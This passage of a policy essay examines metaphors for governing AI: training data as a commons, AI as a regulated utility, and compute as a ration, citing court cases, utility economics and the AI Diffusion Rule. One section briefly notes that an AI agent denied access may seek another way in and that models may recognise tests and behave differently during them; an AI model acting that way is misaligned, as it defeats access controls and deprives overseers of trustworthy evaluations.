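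The main argument for such contracts is that the alternatives are cruder. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) points out that sites trying to keep out AI companies also keep out others. Blocking bots stops archivists from preserving news, and when X began charging for bulk access to posts, researchers lost access too. Creative Commons wants to exempt public-interest uses from the new conditions, so somebody would have to decide which uses qualify.

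### Who is enclosing whom?

Each side of the copyright dispute can accuse the other of enclosure. Macpherson and Tumadóttir call it "extractive enclosure" when AI companies treat shared knowledge as free raw material and lock up the best of it, and "defensive enclosure" when publishers respond with paywalls, blocking and lawsuits. Boyle originally used "enclosure" to criticize the expansion of copyright, so in his terms authors who demand control over training are asking for more enclosure.

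When a company trains on a public web page, everyone else can still use the page, whereas English villagers lost the use of enclosed land. Exclusion begins when a company signs an exclusive deal or a site blocks some visitors. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that several news sites, including those of The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked those of other developers.

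American judges have decided these cases under fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and a court gave final approval in July 2026.

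The settlement compensates authors for piracy, though it is often described as payment for training. Buying half a million books at $20 each would have cost Anthropic $10 million, less than 1% of what it paid in the settlement. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys a copy of a book owes its author nothing more for training on it.

Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta in a similar case because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm. But he warned that training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing books and leave people less reason to write. His concern is close to the worry about the commons. In September 2026, a federal appeals court held that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by using Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing legal search tool, but it distinguished that tool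 from generative AI.

Courts elsewhere disagree about what a model contains. *Keeping the Internet Human* (Hollich, 2026) summarises two rulings. A British court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy because it does not store the works it was trained on, while a German court held that OpenAI infringed by storing song lyrics in its model. In *Like Company v. Google*, a European Union case, training was lawful under an exception for text and data mining, although the outputs might infringe. Commercial developers cannot rely on that exception for works whose owners have opted out in a machine-readable way, so a line in a robots.txt file may have legal force in Europe that it lacks in the United States.

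A victory for either side might not keep knowledge open. If training always required permission, the largest developers could buy licences that a university laboratory could not afford. If training never required permission, more websites would have reason to put their pages behind a login. A commons would need a rule that distinguishes large developers from university laboratories, and copyright law does so only roughly.

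### When sharing is the danger

The risk discussed so far is that people will share too little data, but they could share too much of some biological data. A dataset that records how changes to a virus's genes affect its ability to spread or evade immunity could help a model design a vaccine. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains that the same data could also make a dangerous pathogen easier to design.

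*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026) proposes sorting biological data into Biosecurity Data Levels. Most data would stay open, and only the small portion that significantly increases the potential for misuse would need protection. More than 100 researchers had endorsed an earlier appeal for such safeguards. The levels resemble the biosafety levels that determine which laboratories may handle which microbes, so the proposal draws more on laboratory safety than on the idea of a commons.

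*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, applies the same principle to the finished tools. It would sort them by risk, set criteria for legitimate users, and check applicants' identities. The two proposals complement each other, since a laboratory that cannot get the data might otherwise get a model trained on it.

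Ostrom's first feature fits this case well because a commons, unlike open access, can keep outsiders out. The rest of her list fits badly. Herders who make their own rules suffer if the grass dies, whereas researchers who share viral data benefit from sharing it while people outside the laboratory bear most of the risk. Those people need a say through government or some other body. Small penalties for a first offence also make little sense when one leak cannot be reversed.

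Tiered access would slow some useful research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that praises the proposal, asks how it would have worked at the start of the pandemic. In January 2020 scientists in China posted the virus's genome online, and vaccine designers elsewhere began work within days. A later dataset showing which mutations escape antibodies would help to update a vaccine, but it would also be the sort of data the proposal aims to protect. Yassif, of NTI, considers it an open question whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a broader range.

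These controls are more likely to limit what AI can do than any restriction on general web text. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) describes a US National Academies report that found good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein structures. Laboratories have to run costly experiments to produce more, so a funder could set conditions before the data exists.

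Data that is already public is much harder to control. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect humans and other animals out of the training data for Evo 2, its model of DNA. But anyone can download both the model and the excluded genomes. James Black, who worked on the data-level proposal, showed with colleagues that further training on such genomes could restore some of the missing ability.

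### After the model has learned

A village can punish a herder by closing the pasture and leaving the cows hungry, but a website that blocks an AI developer has no such hold over a model already trained on its pages, and it cannot easily recall the text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, and found that more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from sites that by August 2025 barred Common Crawl from those same pages. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found a similar pattern in a large dataset of images and captions, where 353,000 robots.txt files now named Common Crawl's bot.

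A government can order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, destroy face recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. That remedy works for a small company with one source of data, but a court would hesitate to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars because one website out of a million objected. Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy the pirated files but let it keep its models. Researchers are also trying to remove particular material from trained models, but their methods often hide the knowledge rather than erase it.

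Attribution has similar limits. Harris notes that it generally isn't possible to trace a chatbot's answer to a particular training source, so contributors usually can't show that a given answer depended on their work. Creative Commons argues that developers could have designed their systems differently, and it wants them to name sources where they already can, as when a chatbot looks up a page before answering. A community keeps more control over these searches than over training because the chatbot needs access each time, so a news site can withhold new stories by blocking the search crawler.

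Communities that have kept their data unpublished can still set terms before anyone trains on it. A group of hospitals could let a developer train a model on patient records inside a protected environment like DATALOG's. Blocking downloads of the records would not be enough to protect them, because the model's weights could contain some of them. The hospitals could also keep the model on their own servers, let outsiders query it, and decide together who may use it.

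## AI as electricity: utility regulation or wide diffusion

An electricity company must supply everyone in its area who pays the bill. Some people who compare AI to electricity want AI companies to have the same duty, and want governments to regulate their prices. Others point out that electricity made countries rich by spreading into factories and kitchens. They want governments to help AI spread too, and to regulate particular uses of it instead of the companies that supply it.

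### From the computer utility to the intelligence meter

In the early 1960s a computer filled a room, and few organisations could afford one. *The Cloud Imperative* (Garfinkel, 2011) reports that John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", told an MIT audience in 1961 that computing might one day become a public utility like the telephone system. Subscribers would share a large machine and pay only for the capacity they used.

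MIT soon had a working version. *The Computer Utility and the Community* (Fano, 1967) describes about 180 terminals, on campus and in people's homes, that could dial into either of two computers. Each computer served around 30 people at once by switching rapidly between them. The system recorded how much computer time each person used, much as an electricity meter records consumption, and enforced quotas. Unlike most electricity customers, users also helped to build the service, writing more than half of the system's hundred or so commands.

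Greenberger (1964), in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, examined the comparison with electricity and found it weak in places. Computers were forbidding and far away, while electricity came instantly from a socket. Electricity powered appliances that each did one job, but a general-purpose computer did nearly everything itself. Electricity was also a fairly uniform product that flowed one way, whereas users steered a computation as it ran. Laptops and phones have since brought computers within reach, but computation has become even less uniform, because the same number of tokens can now produce a poem or a tax return.

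Greenberger also noticed that computation, like electricity, cannot be stored, so a supplier must own enough equipment for its busiest hour. He thought the cost of equipment and software might justify a regulated monopoly, but he worried that the industry would lose the stimulus of competition. Two years later the Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill published *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*, a book that, according to History of Information, anticipated many features of cloud computing.

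American regulators seriously considered the idea. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, opened an inquiry in 1966, and Baran (1967), in *The Coming Computer Utility*, described the choice as laissez-faire, licensing or regulation. According to the FCC's notice of April 1970, sixty parties submitted about 3,000 pages of comments. History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1970-1971* recounts that everyone agreed data processing lacked the economies of scale that made local telephone service a monopoly. Although talk of a computer utility was at its height, the FCC left data processing unregulated because it found the market competitive. Telephone companies could enter that market only through separate subsidiaries. The final decision passed in 1971 by four votes to three.

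Personal computers then moved most computing onto people's desks, until cloud companies began renting it out again from large data centres. On his blog Rough Type, the writer Nicholas Carr likens the shift to the cloud to an earlier one, when factories gave up their own generators and bought power from the grid.

In 2017 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, applied the comparison to AI itself and called it "the new electricity". He said that electricity had transformed almost everything a century earlier, and that he had a hard time thinking of an industry AI would not transform (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Ng was describing how many uses AI has, not how many companies should supply it or at what price.

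At an infrastructure conference in March 2026, OpenAI head Sam Altman said he foresaw intelligence becoming a utility that people would buy from OpenAI on a meter, according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. He wanted the supply to be large enough that neither high prices nor central planners would decide who got it. He also borrowed the energy industry's old slogan "too cheap to meter", while admitting that it had not quite worked out.

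Sam Altman's description of intelligence as a metered utility does not necessarily imply any obligations to customers, because many unregulated companies also meter use. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* suggested that the word might imply government subsidies. OpenAI executives had earlier suggested that the government might effectively guarantee their investments, but then backed away from the idea.

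Some people extend the comparison to data. Open Markets Institute's *Competition policy, rigorously applied to AI, will ensure AI benefits the public* calls on governments to regulate cloud computing as a public utility and to treat as public the data that large platforms collect while providing essential services. Chip time resembles electricity much more closely than data or model weights do, so a good argument for regulating the cloud as a utility may not justify regulating what people store and run on it in the same way.

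### How utility prices work

Utility regulation starts from natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Suppose the wires for a town of 10,000 homes cost $10 million a year. One company can cover that by charging each home $1,000. If two companies each built a full set of wires and won half the homes, each would have to charge $2,000. A single network is cheaper, but with no competitor, its owner could charge as much as people would pay for electricity.

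American states settled on a bargain, which Knowledge Problem's *Is Our 20th-Century Grid Up to the Current Task?* describes. A company gets an exclusive territory. In return it accepts a duty to serve, which means that it must supply anyone in the territory who pays, and it must charge similar customers similar prices. A state commission then sets those prices to bring in

annual revenue = operating costs + (allowed return × rate base)

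The rate base is the money investors have put into power stations, wires and other equipment, minus depreciation, the value the equipment has lost with age. Operating costs include fuel, wages and the current year's depreciation.

Now imagine an AI provider under the same rules. It has $100 billion of chips and data centres, all of which its shareholders paid for, and its operating costs are $40 billion a year. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) puts the return that American commissions allow shareholders of electric utilities at about 9.7%. At that rate the AI provider may collect

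$40 billion + (9.7% × $100 billion) = $49.7 billion.

If its customers use 25 quadrillion tokens a year, the price comes to about $2 per million tokens.

Suppose demand then grows by a fifth. The company could build another $20 billion of data centres, or it could pay engineers $1 billion to make its software efficient enough to meet the demand with its existing chips. If it wrote off the new data centres over five years, customers would pay $4 billion for depreciation and $1.94 billion for profit in the first year, plus the extra electricity. The engineers would cost customers only $1 billion. But the company earns no profit on wages under the formula, so its shareholders would make $1.94 billion more that year if it built the data centres.

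The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive in 1962. It is weaker than the raw figures suggest, because the shareholders could have invested their $20 billion elsewhere. If they would have accepted 8%, their gain from building is 1.7% of $20 billion, or $340 million a year. If the commission also allowed only 8%, the gain would disappear. Private American utilities charge households more than publicly owned ones do, and Phenomenal World notes that people still dispute whether the Averch-Johnson effect is the reason.

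Chips would make the incentive stronger in one respect. Power lines last for decades, but chips that lose their value over five years soon drop out of the rate base, and the permitted profit falls with them. The company would have to keep buying chips to keep its profit steady. A commission can refuse to let a utility charge customers for imprudent spending, but here it would have to judge whether an AI company needed its next data centre, which even people in the industry find hard to predict. A formula meant to protect customers from high prices would therefore reward the company for accumulating compute, which is a concern for anyone who hopes that utility regulation would slow the race to build more powerful models.

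### Why Samuel Insull asked for regulation

Electricity companies helped create this system. Samuel Insull, who founded Chicago's Commonwealth Edison, lobbied for it. Private companies at the time faced chaotic competition and a popular movement for cities to own their power supply. Phenomenal World quotes Insull arguing in 1910 that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted" to prevent city ownership. Regulation also made it easier to raise money, because investors accept lower returns from a company with a protected territory and stable earnings.

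The telephone industry had a similar arrangement. Bernard Strassburg, the FCC official in charge of regulating it, recalled that the system had shielded AT&T from competitors and possible government ownership, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC and Computer Inquiry I 1966-1967*. In *The Passing of the Public Utility Concept*, Kahn quotes an earlier economist, Horace Gray, who called it a "delusion" to believe that regulation could reconcile private privilege with the public interest.

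Insull's later career gives Gray some support. State commissions supervised his local companies but could not regulate the pyramid of holding companies above them, which collapsed in the Depression. In 1935 Congress passed a law that broke up the big holding companies and brought the industry under federal regulation.

AI companies now have some of Insull's reasons to welcome regulation. Altman told the conference that OpenAI has to commit to expensive infrastructure long before it earns the revenue. Sanders's bill, which would take half the shares of the largest AI companies, resembles the campaign for city-owned power. A return of 9.7% will hardly tempt investors who hope for far more. But they could come to see a guaranteed return on hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of data centres as a rescue if they lose that hope or if public ownership becomes a serious prospect.

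### Common carriage for the cloud

The most developed legal case for treating AI as a utility relies more on common carriage than on setting prices. Common carriage is the rule that a carrier such as a railway must serve all customers on equal terms. American law has applied such rules to telegraphs, grain elevators and blacksmiths who shod horses. Sitaraman (2026) explains in *AI as a Public Utility* that officials never had a mechanical test for which businesses the rules should cover and decided by family resemblance. Because analogy is part of the legal method here, a good comparison with electricity counts for more than it would in most areas of law.

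The businesses on the list do share some features. They mostly sell services that other people need to do something else, and competition among them tends to work badly. Sometimes having a single supplier is cheapest, sometimes the service becomes more useful as more people join, and sometimes customers find it too hard to leave.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) look for these features in four layers of the AI industry: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They are most concerned about the cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of that market, according to *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali, 2025), and they also develop AI models or invest in companies that do. A start-up may therefore have to rent computers from a competitor, which could give its own models the newest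 chips first.

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest structural separation as one remedy, which would ban companies from running both cloud and AI businesses. They cite as precedent a 1906 law that stopped railways from carrying goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. Cloud companies would then supply a commodity open to all kinds of uses, "like electricity". A milder remedy would let them stay in both businesses but require equal treatment and published prices. That would be harder to enforce, because regulators would have to detect subtle favouritism, and the customers best placed to report it might be afraid to annoy their supplier.

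They would also make it easier for customers to leave. American phone companies must let people keep their numbers when they switch, and a common technical interface could likewise let a business move its software from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rewriting it.

These proposals copy specific mechanisms from earlier utility regulation, so they do fairly well on the influence test. But most of those mechanisms come from railways and telephones, and the argument starts from the small number of suppliers, so Narechania and Sitaraman could have made the same case without mentioning electricity.

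The approach has reached Congress, where Sitaraman gave the Senate a statement on concentration in the AI industry. In October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced a bill that would require AI companies to hold a public charter to operate in the United States, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* (2026). Like an electricity company's franchise, a charter makes permission to operate conditional, but it need not come with a protected territory or regulated prices.

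Some supporters of utility rules are wary of simply reusing old laws. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare the American habit of stretching laws written for other industries to building software on hasty patches, which make each new feature harder to add than the last. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. Their warning also applies to railway law, so the agency would have to adapt the old tools carefully.

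### Competing models and a product that keeps changing

The main objection to treating AI models as utilities is that they face competition, which was also the FCC's reason for leaving computing alone in 1971. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and customers can download others for free. Sitaraman recalls in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the big American AI companies in early 2025 with a model that matched or beat theirs at a fraction of the cost. Altman himself expects the scientific principles behind AI to become common knowledge and to fit on a T-shirt.

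Narechania and Sitaraman reply that competition among models and applications depends on a much more concentrated supply of chips and cloud services. They also doubt that free software will weaken the large companies' dominance. Meta, for example, gave away PyTorch, a popular set of tools for building models, and can now easily use what others build with it. Their reply is convincing about the cloud but does less to show that the models are a natural monopoly. Altman also expects companies to differ most in how much infrastructure they have.

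The speed of change also makes it difficult to regulate AI as a utility. According to Knowledge Problem, the theory of natural monopoly assumes stable technology, fairly predictable demand and regulators who know the costs. Altman said in March 2026 that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about 1,000-fold in roughly a year and a half. At that pace, a price fixed by a commission would be about 100 times too high after a year. Narechania and Sitaraman respond that the industry's structure is fairly stable even though its products are not, and that waiting gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves. Their response supports an equal-treatment rule, which can stay the same as products change, but it does not help a commission set prices.

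The commission would also have to decide what unit to price. Kilowatt-hours are interchangeable, but a token from a weak model is worth less than one from a strong model, and a company paid a fixed price per token could earn more by making its models' answers longer. McNish (2026) lists low product differentiation among the legal criteria for a natural monopoly, along with having held that position for long enough. Models meet neither criterion well. An hour on a particular chip is much more uniform than a token, so the comparison with electricity again works better for the cloud than for the models that run on it.

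Latitude Media's *The case for AI as a public utility*, a sponsored article by an investor at the venture arm of the utility National Grid, reaches a similar conclusion. It favours learning from the electricity industry but warns that copying its regulated monopoly model could discourage the smaller companies that do some of the best work in AI.

### Electricity as a technology to spread

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it keeps improving, has uses in most industries and leads to other inventions. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries get ahead by spreading such technologies through the whole economy, more than by inventing them or dominating a glamorous new industry. Germany led the world in chemicals around 1900, but the United States became the leading economy because it had trained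 large numbers of mechanical engineers who could use new machinery in almost any industry. A government that accepts this argument would shift effort from having the best model to teaching ordinary engineers to use good ones.

A technology can take a long time to spread. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took two more decades to reach about half. At first, owners replaced a big steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

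Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw on this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because hospitals, courts and companies take time to reorganise and demand evidence before relying on it for important work. This gives regulators in each field time to write rules for the uses they understand.

Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands, because they think society would then depend on a few systems that could all fail. They prefer defences close to where the harm would occur. For example, a model that helps write a polite email to an accounts department cannot distinguish a supplier from a thief, but an email filter has a better chance because it can check where the message came from.

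Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as evidence about how economies change, so readers can check their case against steam engines or computers. They borrow no mechanism from the electricity industry. Training engineers is sensible for almost any new technology, so the comparison probably influenced expectations about how fast economies change more than it produced particular proposals.

Electricity spread in the United States partly through government intervention. According to Phenomenal World, private companies had judged much of rural America not worth serving, and the Rural Electrification Administration, a New Deal agency, brought power to nearly all of it in under two decades. Ramzanali likewise treats AI as a "normal" technology but still proposes utility rules for the cloud, partly because broad access has helped American technology before. The two camps disagree mainly about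 whether AI's suppliers will spread it widely without government intervention.

### A current has no goals

Both camps tend to treat AI as inert until a person applies it. An electric current can start a fire, but it stops at an open switch. An AI agent that is denied access to part of a computer system may look for another way in, because it is trying to finish a task and can choose its own steps. Rules about prices do not address this behavior, and rules about uses address it only if the person who set the task could foresee what the agent would do.

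Metering also doesn't show what very large customers use AI for. Altman expects a model's work on a single valuable problem to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and someday billions. A utility commission would ask whether such a customer was paying the published price, but someone worried about advanced AI would want to know what the problem was.

A duty to serve everyone makes it harder to refuse the people most likely to cause harm. Suppose a provider handles two billion requests a day, and 200 of them, or one in ten million, are for help with something catastrophic. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks only one in a thousand harmless requests will stop 190 dangerous requests and about two million harmless ones. Under a strict duty to serve, every customer wrongly blocked would have grounds for complaint, and the company would have a legal reason to loosen the filter.

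Common carriage has always had exceptions, and Narechania and Sitaraman allow for limited ones. U.S. airlines, for example, may refuse to carry a passenger they believe is a danger to the flight. Congress could write a similar exception for AI, but it would be hard to word. Providers could use a vague exception to turn away competitors in the name of safety, while attackers could learn from a precise one which requests to disguise.

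People who favour diffusion can answer that attacks should be stopped at a later step, for example by a company that makes DNA to order and can check what its customers want. This works where an attack has to pass through a business that can inspect it. The slow pace of adoption is less reassuring, because criminals can use a model without the committees, training and new insurance that a hospital needs before relying on one.

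A better defense of the comparison is that electricity was dangerous too, and people made it much safer without asking power companies to judge their customers. In the 1890s, American insurers alarmed by fires paid to have electrical equipment tested. The first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897, 15 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Such codes require fuses that cut off dangerous currents and wiring that inspectors can check, and independent laboratories test appliances before shops sell them. The equivalents for AI would be outside testing before release, automatic limits on how much an agent can spend or how many machines it can control, and the power to shut it down.

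These rules are the most useful thing that AI policy could borrow from electricity, because they deal with design, which rate regulation and rules about uses both largely ignore. However, they were written mainly to prevent accidents and offer little protection against deliberate harm. Inspection is also less reliable for AI models than for wiring, because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

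Electrical rules have also often followed disasters. In February 2021 a winter storm left more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses without power. The state then required power companies to protect their equipment against the cold, and the grid held through another severe storm in January 2026, as Phenomenal World reports. Engineers in Texas could learn from the first storm because frozen equipment fails in much the same way each time. Anyone writing a code for advanced AI would have to anticipate some failures that nobody has yet seen, relying on tests that the model might recognise as tests.

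## Compute as a ration: country caps, public supply and individual entitlements

Under rationing, an authority decides how much of a scarce good each person, company or country may have. In a market, the good goes to whoever bids most, and under a prohibition nobody may have it. Rationed goods need not be free. British households in the Second World War needed ration books to buy sugar, but they still paid the grocer for it.

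The sugar ration limited how much a rich family could buy and gave a poor family a fair chance of finding some in the shop. Plans for compute usually do only one of these. The United States planned to cap most countries' chip imports without guaranteeing them any supply, while public computing programmes give researchers some computing time without limiting how many chips Google can buy.

Governments can ration chip time because it is easy to count, access to it can be restricted, and one developer's use leaves less for others. Rationing makes little sense for data, which many developers can copy and use at once.

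### Quotas and reserves

Sastry and colleagues call this use of compute "allocation". They argue that governments could steer AI by changing who gets chips, for instance by giving cheap chip time to people working on cyberdefence or vaccines. Governments could also shift compute towards poorer countries, or jointly fund one large cluster, as they did for CERN's particle accelerators.

Allocation could also change the speed of the whole field. The simplest way is an annual quota on AI chip production, but Sastry and colleagues see several problems with it. Prices would rise, hurting those who already struggle to afford compute. Chipmakers would probably lose profits and oppose the policy, and they would have less reason to build factories that take years to finish. A quota also wouldn't let the government choose who gets the chips.

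Their alternative is a compute reserve. One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, then sell or rent them out at a pace they considered safe. In one example, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months. If it decides that AI is advancing somewhat too fast for society to adapt, buyers receive half of what they ordered and the reserve keeps the rest for at least another six months. Chipmakers still sell everything they make, so they keep building factories.

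Sastry and colleagues cite the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, OPEC and central banks as signs that a chip reserve is feasible. Central banks are the closest match because they regularly adjust the flow of money for the sake of the whole economy, whereas the petroleum reserve stores crude mostly for emergencies. The reserve's operator could also earn money by renting out chips for graphics or low-risk research. But at the rate NVIDIA was selling to data centres in late 2026, buying most of the supply would cost around $400 billion a year before the reserve resold anything. Sastry and colleagues also point out that societies rarely give officials the power to set the pace of a whole technical field.

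OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) also names the petroleum reserve as a model, but for a plan with nearly the opposite purpose. It proposed an "American AI Leadership Reserve", through which the country would secure long-term access to compute by contract. On the influence test, the metaphor is mostly decorative here, because long-term purchase contracts are an ordinary way to finance construction and have little to do with storing oil. OpenAI depends on an enormous build-out of data centres, so it had good reason to want the government as a guaranteed customer.

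### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt to ration compute was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule's text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), warns that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

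The rule sorted countries into three tiers (Harithas, *The AI Diffusion Framework*, 2025). Eighteen close allies, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could import advanced chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal. All other countries were in the middle tier and faced a cap, which put Switzerland, India and Poland in the same group as Yemen. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (SemiAnalysis, 2025) explains that ownership counted as well as location, because the rule classed a company by the home country of its ultimate parent. It gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner.

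BIS measured the caps in total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip at the time, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined score of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s, which Harithas prices at roughly $1.25 billion.

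The hardware formula from the first section converts the cap into a training run. At 40% utilisation, a day's work for all the chips together is

50,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

so they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. This is an awkward result for the rule. Harithas explains that it put the frontier at 10²⁶ FLOP and aimed to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind it. A country that gave its whole allowance to one developer could have got there in two months. Officials could have refused to license such an order, though, and most countries would have divided the chips among banks, universities and cloud companies that mainly wanted to run models.

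Harithas argues that the caps were less generous than they looked, because an allowance of 50,000 H100s would have covered only 21,987 of the newer B200 chips or 13,192 GB300s. But each newer chip does more work, and 21,987 B200s have about the same combined 16-bit speed as 50,000 H100s. The GB300's score under the caps depends on its speed with 4-bit numbers, so a developer who needed longer numbers would have lost some capacity by choosing it. Otherwise, the caps shrank only relative to countries that had none.

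### Ways around the cap

Small orders did not count towards a country's cap. The rule let any one recipient import chips with a combined score of 26.9 million each calendar year without a licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, which would take nearly five years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A university could have bought a useful cluster this way. But ten companies that each bought the maximum for three years would have imported about 51,000 H100s, as many as the cap allowed for the whole country. Rhodium Group adds that weaker chips, such as NVIDIA's H20, did not count either.

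The biggest exception was for companies that accepted American conditions. A middle-tier company could apply for its own allowance if it met strict security standards and showed that it was reducing its dependence on Chinese suppliers. This allowance was set to rise to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027, more than six times its country's cap. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that these chips would not have counted against the national total.

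The cap looks more like a bargaining tool than a ration. A wartime government cut the sugar allowance to make sugar last, whereas BIS kept the basic allowance low partly so that anyone who wanted more compute would have to accept American supervision.

American companies got better terms. They could obtain one authorisation to build data centres across the middle tier, provided they kept at least half their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

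The caps never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that BIS promised a replacement. The administration complained that the rule would burden companies and had downgraded dozens of friendly countries to second-class status. That same week it announced a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates, another middle-tier country. Under the deal, the country would receive about ten times as many chips each year as the cap would have allowed over three years.

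*Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, discusses the rule in terms of quotas on a resource, and the rule did treat compute as a uniform quantity that officials could measure out. But there is little evidence that the resource metaphor shaped the rule. Its licences, exceptions and lists of approved buyers all came from existing export law, and the United States had restricted chip sales to China since 2022. Rivalry with China and concern about smuggling explain the rest. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave both as reasons for keeping the rule and making it stricter.

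### Public computers

Public programmes try to help researchers who are outbid for chips. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies contribute time on their supercomputers, companies donate chip time and software, and researchers apply for a share. The pilot had supported several hundred projects by 2025. A federal task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years to build the full version. NVIDIA's data-centre business took in more than that every three days in late 2026.

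California's version, CalCompute, has been slower to arrive. State legislators first proposed this public cluster in SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* reports that OpenAI lobbied Governor Newsom to veto the bill, which he did, and that the company later presented similar ideas about access as its own. A law that Newsom signed in September 2025 revived CalCompute, but it only directs a group of experts to design the cluster and report by January 2027.

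Europe and India have more hardware. By October 2025, the European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories", where start-ups and researchers can use public supercomputers and get help from specialists. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 NVIDIA chips and cost around €500 million. The EU also wants several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. In India, private companies own most of the chips the government offers, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost when approved users rent them. This brought the average price down to about 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour. By the end of 2025 the scheme covered more than 38,000 chips, and its parent programme had a five-year budget of about $1.2 billion.

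The Indian start-up Sarvam AI received 4,096 H100s for six months to train a model. At 40% utilisation, these chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, a quarter of the old American reporting threshold. That is enough to train a serious model in Indian languages, but not one of the world's best.

The leading companies have far more compute. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's computing capacity at about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If each H100 and its share of the cooling uses about 1.4 kilowatts, that is enough to power more than 1.3 million H100s. India's whole pool was less than 3% as large, and JUPITER's less than 2%. The practical gap is even wider, because the public programmes split their chips among many projects, while OpenAI can devote a large part of its fleet to one.

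Governments didn't need a metaphor to come up with these programmes, which ordinary science funding and industrial policy explain well. The US National Science Foundation has paid for shared supercomputers since the 1980s, and Europe and India both want their own AI companies, as they once wanted their own aircraft and steel industries.

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) treats compute as a commodity to be traded rather than rationed. It proposes developing a financial market for compute so that laboratories need not commit to a cloud company for years, and says spot and forward markets solved a similar problem for other goods in America. A laboratory could then agree in January on a price for chip time in June. The mechanism suits compute fairly well, since an hour on one H100 is much like an hour on another. It does not help a laboratory that cannot afford the market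 price, which may be why the plan also keeps NAIRR.

### A slice of GPT-7

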